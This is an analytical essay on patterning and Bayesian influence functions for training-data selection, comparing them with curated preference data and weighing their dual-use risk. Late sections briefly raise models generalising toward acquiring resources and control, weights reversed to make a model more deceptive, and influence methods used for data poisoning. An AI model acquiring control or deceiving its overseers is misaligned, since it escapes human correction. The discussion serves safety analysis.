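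A quality classifier's scores are the easiest to reuse for a larger model, because they don't depend on the model being trained. In the toxicity experiment, tokens selected with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for a 1-billion-parameter model. Patterning compares well on reuse within the Gemma family, at least for one narrow bias, but its weights had much less effect on Llama.

But rankings from small models aren't always reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examines this problem using 23 data recipes that differ in how they mix sources, filter for quality and remove duplicates. Matlin and colleagues cite it among the evidence that rankings from small models can fail to match how useful the data turns out to be.

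### What would susceptibilities add?

The BIF has an advantage over EK-FAC because it doesn't need the Hessian, but quality classifiers, representation similarity and gradient similarity don't need it either. Unlike those three methods, the BIF takes the shape of the loss landscape into account, which would be worth the extra computation only if it led to better data choices. In the one retraining test that Kreer and colleagues ran on a language model, the BIF did worse than gradient similarity.

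The BIF's token-level scores might be useful for a small dataset, since document-level scores were too coarse in the toxicity experiment. EK-FAC can also score individual training tokens, but it normally scores them against a whole target passage, and scoring them against each target token separately would take a lot of memory.

Patterning can balance several goals at once, whereas the methods in DATE-LM give each document one score. Jiao and colleagues observe that it is unclear which target examples a developer should use to improve general ability. With patterning, the developer could give each ability its own target.

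This benefit comes from the pseudo-inverse, though, and doesn't depend on sampling from the posterior. A developer could fill the same kind of matrix with gradient similarities and solve for the weights the same way. With only a few goals, this would take about one training pass over the data instead of 133. Nobody appears to have compared the two matrices, so we don't know how much of patterning's effect on the reward model came from susceptibilities and how much from the pseudo-inverse.

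Susceptibilities differ more from existing methods when the target is part of the model's internal structure. Quality classifiers and benchmark scores don't provide the information in Wang and Murfet's attention-head observables, although Chen and colleagues got similar control over induction heads with classical influence functions. A developer who only wants higher benchmark scores has little reason to target a particular head, because no one knows which internal structures would produce a broad improvement.

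### Curated preference data

The comparison is more concrete for reward models. Human reviewers and AI models curated the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2 on a very large scale. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.5% and the patterned Gemma model scored 56.6%. Wang and colleagues reproduce the published results alongside their own.

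| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, three-observable patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 71.3 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
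| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Much of the 37-point gap on Hard may come from the amount of training data, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between curation and patterning. Wang and colleagues trained on 74,508 pairs and added no new ones. The main V2 dataset had 26 million pairs, about 350 times as many, and the best model used a set of 40 million.

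The base model also matters. Within the V2 series, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 points higher on Hard than Qwen3 8B, although the two are about the same size. Gemma 2 9B is another base model, and nobody has published a version of it trained on the V2 data.

Comparing the two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B removes that difference. The main V2 version was 37 points more accurate than the earlier model on Hard and 21 points more accurate on Normal, where both answers have the same style. Patterning raised accuracy only on Hard, whereas the larger dataset also made the model better at judging content.

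Even this comparison is imperfect because the training procedures may differ. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the earlier Skywork dataset, and their model scored 86.2% on Easy, almost 16 points above the published Skywork model with the same base model. Its average was also higher, at 68.1%. A difference of a few points between reward models from separate groups is therefore weak evidence about their data.

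The smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, came within two points of the patterned Gemma on Hard and beat it by 17 points on Easy and 9 on Normal. OffsetBias, whose developers wrote training pairs specifically to counter style bias, matched the patterned Gemma on Hard and beat it on the other splits. For a developer who can collect suitable data, these approaches look much more effective than patterning.

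Patterning may be more useful when new data is unavailable or too expensive, or when a fault remains after curation. Wang and colleagues present patterning and curation as compatible. But at the rate in their experiment, scoring all 26 million V2 pairs with a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 700,000 GPU-hours, so a developer would probably have to work from a sample.

Influence-based pruning is a closer alternative because it also works with existing pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used it in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) to improve a reward model's accuracy. No published test compares it with patterning on the same model and data.

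### A test that would settle the question

Matlin and colleagues propose a way to compare attribution with methods that need less computation, and it would also suit susceptibilities. Their main requirement is that every method gets the same total amount of computation, including what it uses for measurement. A method that needs little computation to score the data can use the rest for more training or for trying other mixtures.

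Their example uses a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text. Scoring all of that text with a 400-draw BIF would take as much computation as training on more than 1,300 billion tokens, so susceptibilities would have to start from a sample. The test could run as follows:

1. Measure susceptibilities for 50 million tokens, with the losses on a range of unrelated tasks as observables. This takes about two-thirds as much computation as the original training run.
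2. Solve for the weights that should lower all of these losses, and train a small classifier to predict the weights from the text.
3. Use the classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate collection of 20 billion, and train a new model on them.
4. Train competing models on data chosen at random, by a quality classifier, by perplexity, by representation similarity and by adjusting the mixture. Let each of them spend the computation it saved, which would pay for up to 6.7 billion extra training tokens.
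5. Test every model on tasks that had no part in the scoring, with at least three training runs per method.

Matlin and colleagues would count attribution as successful if it clearly beat the best competing method on these new tasks, lowered accuracy on other abilities by no more than half a point, and raised perplexity by no more than 1%. If it failed for two abilities, they would consider their case for attribution refuted at that scale.

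Two more comparisons would identify the source of any gain. Researchers could train one model with weights computed by the same pseudo-inverse method, using gradient similarities in place of susceptibilities. If it did equally well, the posterior sampling would be unnecessary. They could train another with the patterning weights shuffled among the examples. This would show whether the gain depended on which examples got more weight or whether any uneven weighting had the same effect.

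Researchers could run a smaller test almost immediately, because the DATE-LM software accepts scores from any method. They could submit BIF scores for the fine-tuning task and compare them with the existing results. The three random selections in the benchmark ranged from 59.4% to 60.9% on the general-knowledge test. If other methods vary as much, researchers would need about nine runs of each method to detect a one-point gain reliably.

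For reward models, the researchers could compare patterning with influence-based pruning, a well-tuned correction for length, and a version of the patterning equation that uses gradient similarities. They would give each method the same pairs and base model, and keep half of the RM-Bench prompts for the final test. To include curation, they could draw a fixed number of pairs from the 40-million-pair pool, then separately reweight that sample with patterning and have human and AI reviewers filter it.

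## Would these tools advance capabilities more than safety?

Susceptibilities and BIFs would speed up capabilities if four premises were all true:

1. Better data selection makes models more capable.
2. Researchers can aim these tools at capability.
3. The tools select data better than methods that take less computation.
4. AI developers would adopt them.

Even then, the research might do more for safety than for capabilities, so the worry also depends on how strong the safety case is.

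### Does better data selection make models more capable?

Better training data can make a model more capable. Jesse Hoogland, then executive director of Timaeus, gave the example of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model from Microsoft that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on some difficult benchmarks. Its developers trained it on 50 kinds of synthetic data, which GPT-4o had generated from a varied collection of existing text. They also changed the mixture during training, and gave extra weight to long documents only once the model could use them.

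One skeptical reader replied to Hoogland that training can greatly improve a model's performance on tasks with checkable answers without making it more capable in general. Phi-4 is also better evidence for the benefits of creating data than of selecting it. When researchers compared ways of selecting existing web text, even the best methods beat random selection by only about a point. Patterning reweights existing examples, so that smaller gain is probably a better guide than Phi-4 to how much it would improve capabilities.

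Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure how much less computation newer models need to reach the same score. This combines the effects of better data, architectures and training methods, so the estimates don't settle whether these tools would advance capabilities more than safety.

### Can researchers aim the tools at capability?

The mathematics allows these tools to advance capabilities more than safety, because an observable can be the loss on any benchmark. The percolation experiment has already used a susceptibility to choose data that improved a narrow skill.

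So far, Wang and Murfet have tried to preserve general capability. They measured their language models' overall loss to check that their changes had not destroyed other internal structure. They edited the training text by hand in two ways. Adding closing brackets left the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. Shortening runs of spaces raised it slightly, but the difference nearly disappeared on text without such runs. Changing a model's internal structure therefore need not change its general ability much, and nobody knows which structures would bring broad gains.

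Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expected it to become a much larger part of training. A model trained this way learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour affects its training data. The patterning experiments instead assigned weights to a fixed set of examples. A developer could try reweighting the tasks that a model practises on, but the measurements might go out of date as the model's behaviour changed. The same problem limits safety uses, because alignment methods will also have to work for agents.

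### Would they beat methods that take less computation?

The argument that these tools would advance capabilities is weakest for general language models. No published test compares patterning with standard ways of choosing data for such a model, and the indirect evidence favours the standard methods. Scoring an example with a Bayesian influence function also takes over 100 times as much computation as training on it once. A developer interested only in benchmark scores could use that computation for more training.

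Safety researchers may not be able to use more training instead of these tools, because if two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, more training on the same data may not produce the safer one. The computation these tools need is therefore a bigger obstacle to capability uses than to safety uses that target internal structure. The difference is smaller when the safety target is a benchmark loss, since simpler methods can also correct biases that a benchmark exposes.

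The balance could change, because if Wang and colleagues are right about preference data, the same reasoning should apply to data for coding or science. They appeal to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. They point out that good preference data is expensive and that human intuition limits how finely people can shape a reward model by hand, so they propose measuring the effect of every example instead.

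In a 2024 interview with Filan, Daniel Murfet warned that the effects of theory are especially hard to forecast. Experiments tend to yield insight in proportion to the effort put into them, but a theoretical advance can explain many things at once. Murfet said his own assessment of the risk might look "extremely foolish" within six months. The lack of a capability result today is therefore only weak evidence about what the tools could do in several years.

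### Would developers adopt them?

If the tools did select data better, developers would have a commercial reason to use them and would face few barriers to doing so. The published papers describe the method in detail. Timaeus listed a Python package for this kind of research among its outputs in 2023, and at least one reader of Hoogland's post on the BIF was experimenting with the published code.

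The safety benefits depend on adoption too. Resolution hopes that a better understanding of deep learning will soon improve how leading developers align their models, for example through changes to post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant). It concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train their most advanced models. It does have the attention of Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who covered its launch and argued that the world needs better alignment before AI systems start to improve themselves.

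A company that adopted the tools for safety would have to build software that samples from a model's local posterior and records losses on millions of examples. Its capabilities researchers could then use the same software with other benchmarks, so they would avoid much of the practical difficulty of applying the tools to their own work.

### Why control over generalisation could make AI safer

Developers already align models through their training data, and the argument that these tools help safety starts there. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers control the data but don't understand how it shapes a model's internal structure, or how that structure determines what the model does in new situations.

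They cite research in which further training easily undid safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the original changes were shallow. They also discuss the possibility that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that a model in an unfamiliar situation might keep its skills but lose the good behaviour it learned in training. If so, better control over generalisation would help with a problem that affects alignment more than capabilities.

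Ordinary data may also teach a model things that no developer intended. Acquiring resources and control is useful for many goals, so the pattern is common in the world. Wang and Murfet suggest that this general behaviour may be simpler for a model to represent than the best policy for each separate task. The posterior could then favour it, as in their example of the agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

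Wang and Murfet would again use patterning to make the unwanted behaviour more complex. Someone would first have to specify which internal structures are desirable. Wang and Murfet suggest studying known cases of misalignment to find their structural signatures, which developers could then turn into targets. They call all of these applications "prospective".

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider whether developers need this understanding, given that trial and error has worked well for improving capabilities. They compare AI to the steam engine, which early engineers improved by tinkering. Accidents became more serious as pressures and temperatures rose, and making engines safe required a deeper understanding of thermodynamics.

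The comparison also illustrates the worry about spillover, because thermodynamics helped engineers build more powerful and efficient engines. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objections that theory may be unnecessary and that a deep understanding may be out of reach, but they don't discuss whether such an understanding would advance capabilities.

### Control can serve any goal

The main objection to this case is that control over generalisation would help a developer pursue almost any goal. One constraint Wang and Murfet suggest is that a model's computations "should not differ significantly" between certain data distributions. A safety researcher could apply this constraint to test conditions and real use, so that a model behaves the same way in both. A company selling a coding agent could apply it to familiar and unfamiliar software, which might make the agent more capable. A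 malicious developer could also suppress a model's response to signs that a request is harmful.

Resolution accepts part of this objection. It says that singular learning theory might identify "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not how to set them. It relies on scalable oversight for the settings, a field that aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The safety benefit of patterning therefore depends on progress in another field, while a developer who wants higher benchmark scores can already use those scores as the target.

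Although patterning is a neutral tool, it could help safety more than capabilities. Developers can measure coding ability directly and keep whatever data improves it, but they can't do this for behaviour that appears only in situations they are unable to test. A reliable measure of internal structure would be most useful for that behaviour, which is the best reason to expect a greater benefit to safety.

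The bracket and reward-model experiments did not test that advantage, because both relied on behavioural tests the researchers already had. In a stronger demonstration, researchers would correct a fault that no available behavioural test could reveal, then confirm the result with a test held out until the end.

### Murfet's argument about theory

Murfet told Filan that the danger depends mainly on whether progress in capabilities stalls for lack of theory. If it does, a better understanding of how data relates to internal structure might help someone get past the obstacle by designing a better architecture. Otherwise, AI systems will reach dangerous levels of capability anyway, and more theory will make little difference to when that happens.

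Filan pointed out that the answer also depends on whether alignment needs new theory. The two questions give four cases.

| | Alignment needs new theory | Alignment doesn't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities need new theory | Weigh how much the research would speed up each | Avoid the research |
| Capabilities don't need new theory | Pursue the research | Weigh how much the research would speed up each |

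Murfet thought that capabilities had advanced with essentially no theory, and that alignment might be a different kind of problem. He and his colleagues tried to favour work that would help alignment more than capabilities, but he admitted that they had no systematic way to estimate the ratio of the two benefits. He said they would have to reconsider if progress in capabilities stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

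No such plateau has occurred since. In 2026, Resolution cited the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and an AI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody has reported that singular learning theory contributed to either. By Murfet's reasoning, this progress makes the research less dangerous than it would be if capabilities had stalled.

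Developers have continued to make progress without the theory behind these tools, but the theory could still speed them up. If patterning reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a fifth, for example, developers would sooner reach a level that they would have reached eventually, or go further with the same budget.

The theory could also now lead to capability gains more directly. Murfet gave the interview before the first patterning experiments, and the main danger he described was that someone would use the theory to design better architectures. Patterning produces a weight for each training example, and a developer can use these weights in the next training run without inventing anything.

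Murfet also said that theory would look less necessary for safety, and more dangerous, if empirical work at the large AI companies made real progress on the core problems of alignment while capabilities stalled. Resolution believes that this empirical work is unlikely to provide confidence in a superintelligent system before the companies train it. This is an informed judgement, but it is also the premise on which Resolution's founders started the organisation.

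### What the researchers and their critics have said

When Timaeus launched in 2023, it acknowledged that fundamental progress in its field could contribute to "further acceleration in AI capabilities in the medium term". It said it was seeking advice from other alignment researchers and would have "institutional forms" in place to handle the risk by the end of its first research sprint, but it did not describe these forms.

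Timaeus saw a similar risk in encouraging more scientists to work on alignment, since some might go on to advance capabilities. It argued that scientists were becoming interested anyway, and that it could influence when they began to contribute and what they worked on. This reasoning applies less well to patterning, because few other groups were developing susceptibilities, and those that were might not have done so without Timaeus.

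Hoogland has focused on the benefits. When he introduced the BIF, he wrote that Timaeus considered such techniques "on the critical path to safety", because developers would need better tools for steering models if alignment continued to work through training data. He later wrote that the tools could be used for "active control" as well as interpretation, and he has talked about eventually controlling capabilities.

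Control over capabilities could make AI safer, for instance by letting a developer stop a model from learning how to make weapons. Timaeus had hoped from the start to prevent dangerous capabilities from developing. But a method precise enough to remove one skill without harming the others would probably also help a developer strengthen a chosen skill.

In his note on Phi-4, Hoogland predicted that AI systems would increasingly curate and generate the data for their successors, and would soon optimise their own training curricula. He was writing about the industry in general and did not mention his group's tools. But such systems would need a way to estimate which data helps, and an accurate version of the BIF that needs little compute could provide one.

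Nobody appears to have published a detailed argument that patterning in particular would speed up capabilities. The closest public criticism concerns Resolution's plan to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen, who joined the organisation to work on the theory of agents, worried that the automation work might contribute to research that improves AI capabilities and "possibly reduces the time we have left". His best guess was that Resolution would avoid such research, but he did not want his joining to count as "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything it does.

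Gillen also thinks work to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. Someone who shares this view would need much stronger evidence of a safety benefit before accepting even a small acceleration of capabilities.

A reply to the AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* agrees with Ngo that a lot of research is inevitably dual use, meaning it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The reply argues for avoiding approaches that are often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. By this standard, patterning with benchmark losses looks worse than patterning with structural targets, because a benchmark target might be enough to raise test scores, but Wang and Murfet's safety proposals depend on shaping mechanisms that tests can miss.

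### What does a dual-use review involve?

Resolution says it will publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". It wants to publish openly because this makes collaboration with other organisations more productive. Neither its launch post nor its grant announcement explains who carries out the review, what would fail it, or whether outsiders have a say.

Its published work gives some indication of how the policy works in practice. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang et al., September 2026) appeared about three months after the launch and explains how to set a target, compute the weights and reuse them on other models. If the paper went through the review, the reviewers evidently thought that a working method for reweighting data was safe to publish, at least when the demonstration corrected a bias.

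Other fields have more experience with such reviews. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting where participants discussed how publishers handle sensitive work. Existing approaches include author declarations, expert review and ways to escalate difficult cases. Participants also discussed the tension between preventing misuse and letting other scientists reproduce results, and noted that authors can avoid a publisher's checks by releasing work elsewhere.

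That weakness matters because researchers in this field often release results as preprints or forum posts before any journal or conference reviews them. A useful check would have to take place inside the researchers' own organisation. Researchers using patterning could state whether they aim to make a narrow correction or to lower loss on many unrelated tasks. They could also report any unintended broad gain, and a reviewer could refer such cases to outside experts before publication.

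Resolution plans to spend its grant on small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs", so it is unlikely to train a more capable frontier model itself. This limit offers less protection if Resolution publishes a method, because a company with more computing power could apply that method at a larger scale.

### What could researchers withhold?

It is too late to withhold the basic method, because the patterning equation, the sampling procedure and many of the settings are public, and a capable team could write its own code. Resolution could still withhold future improvements that reduce the computation required, or share them only with groups working to reduce risks from AI. Computation is the main barrier to using the tools for capabilities, so a predictor that estimated susceptibilities accurately with a hundredth of the computation could matter more than the original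 equation.

Withholding code would slow others down but not stop them. It would matter most when finding sampling settings that work takes a long time, as it would for large language models. Withholding code would also make errors harder for other safety researchers to find. This drawback is already significant because no independent group has yet replicated the reward-model result.

Computed weights should be considered separately because they transfer between models, at least within the Gemma family. A file with one weight for each of the reward model's training pairs would be only about 300 kilobytes, but it would spare the recipient the 2,000 GPU-hours of measurement. If someone computed weights for a widely used dataset, and training with them improved general ability, a single release could help many developers.

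Weights for a narrow correction carry less risk. A user could approximately reverse the correction by subtracting each weight from 2, so that 1.2 becomes 0.8, but this would only produce a reward model with a stronger preference for long answers. Reversing a more serious correction, such as one that reduces a model's willingness to deceive, might produce a more deceptive model. Attackers can also use influence methods for data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change a model's behaviour.

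The susceptibility matrix is riskier to share than a list of data weights. The list serves one target, but anyone with the matrix can solve for weights that target any combination of the observables, using very little computing. The fifteen-observable matrix for the reward model has only about 1.1 million entries. Someone could use it to target lower loss on every part of RM-Bench instead of the bias correction that Wang and colleagues chose. A similar matrix with rows for mathematics, coding and science would let someone test capability targets right away.

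Researchers could therefore publish the weights for a safety correction and keep the matrix private. Outsiders could retrain a model to check that the weights work, but they couldn't check how the researchers calculated them or search for a target with fewer side effects. Trusted reviewers with access to the full matrix could do both.

Keeping the tools from the large AI companies would remove much of the safety benefit, because these companies train the models that Resolution most wants to make safer. They are also best able to use the tools to advance capabilities. Resolution could share a method on condition that only a company's safety team uses it, but it would have difficulty checking whether the company complied.
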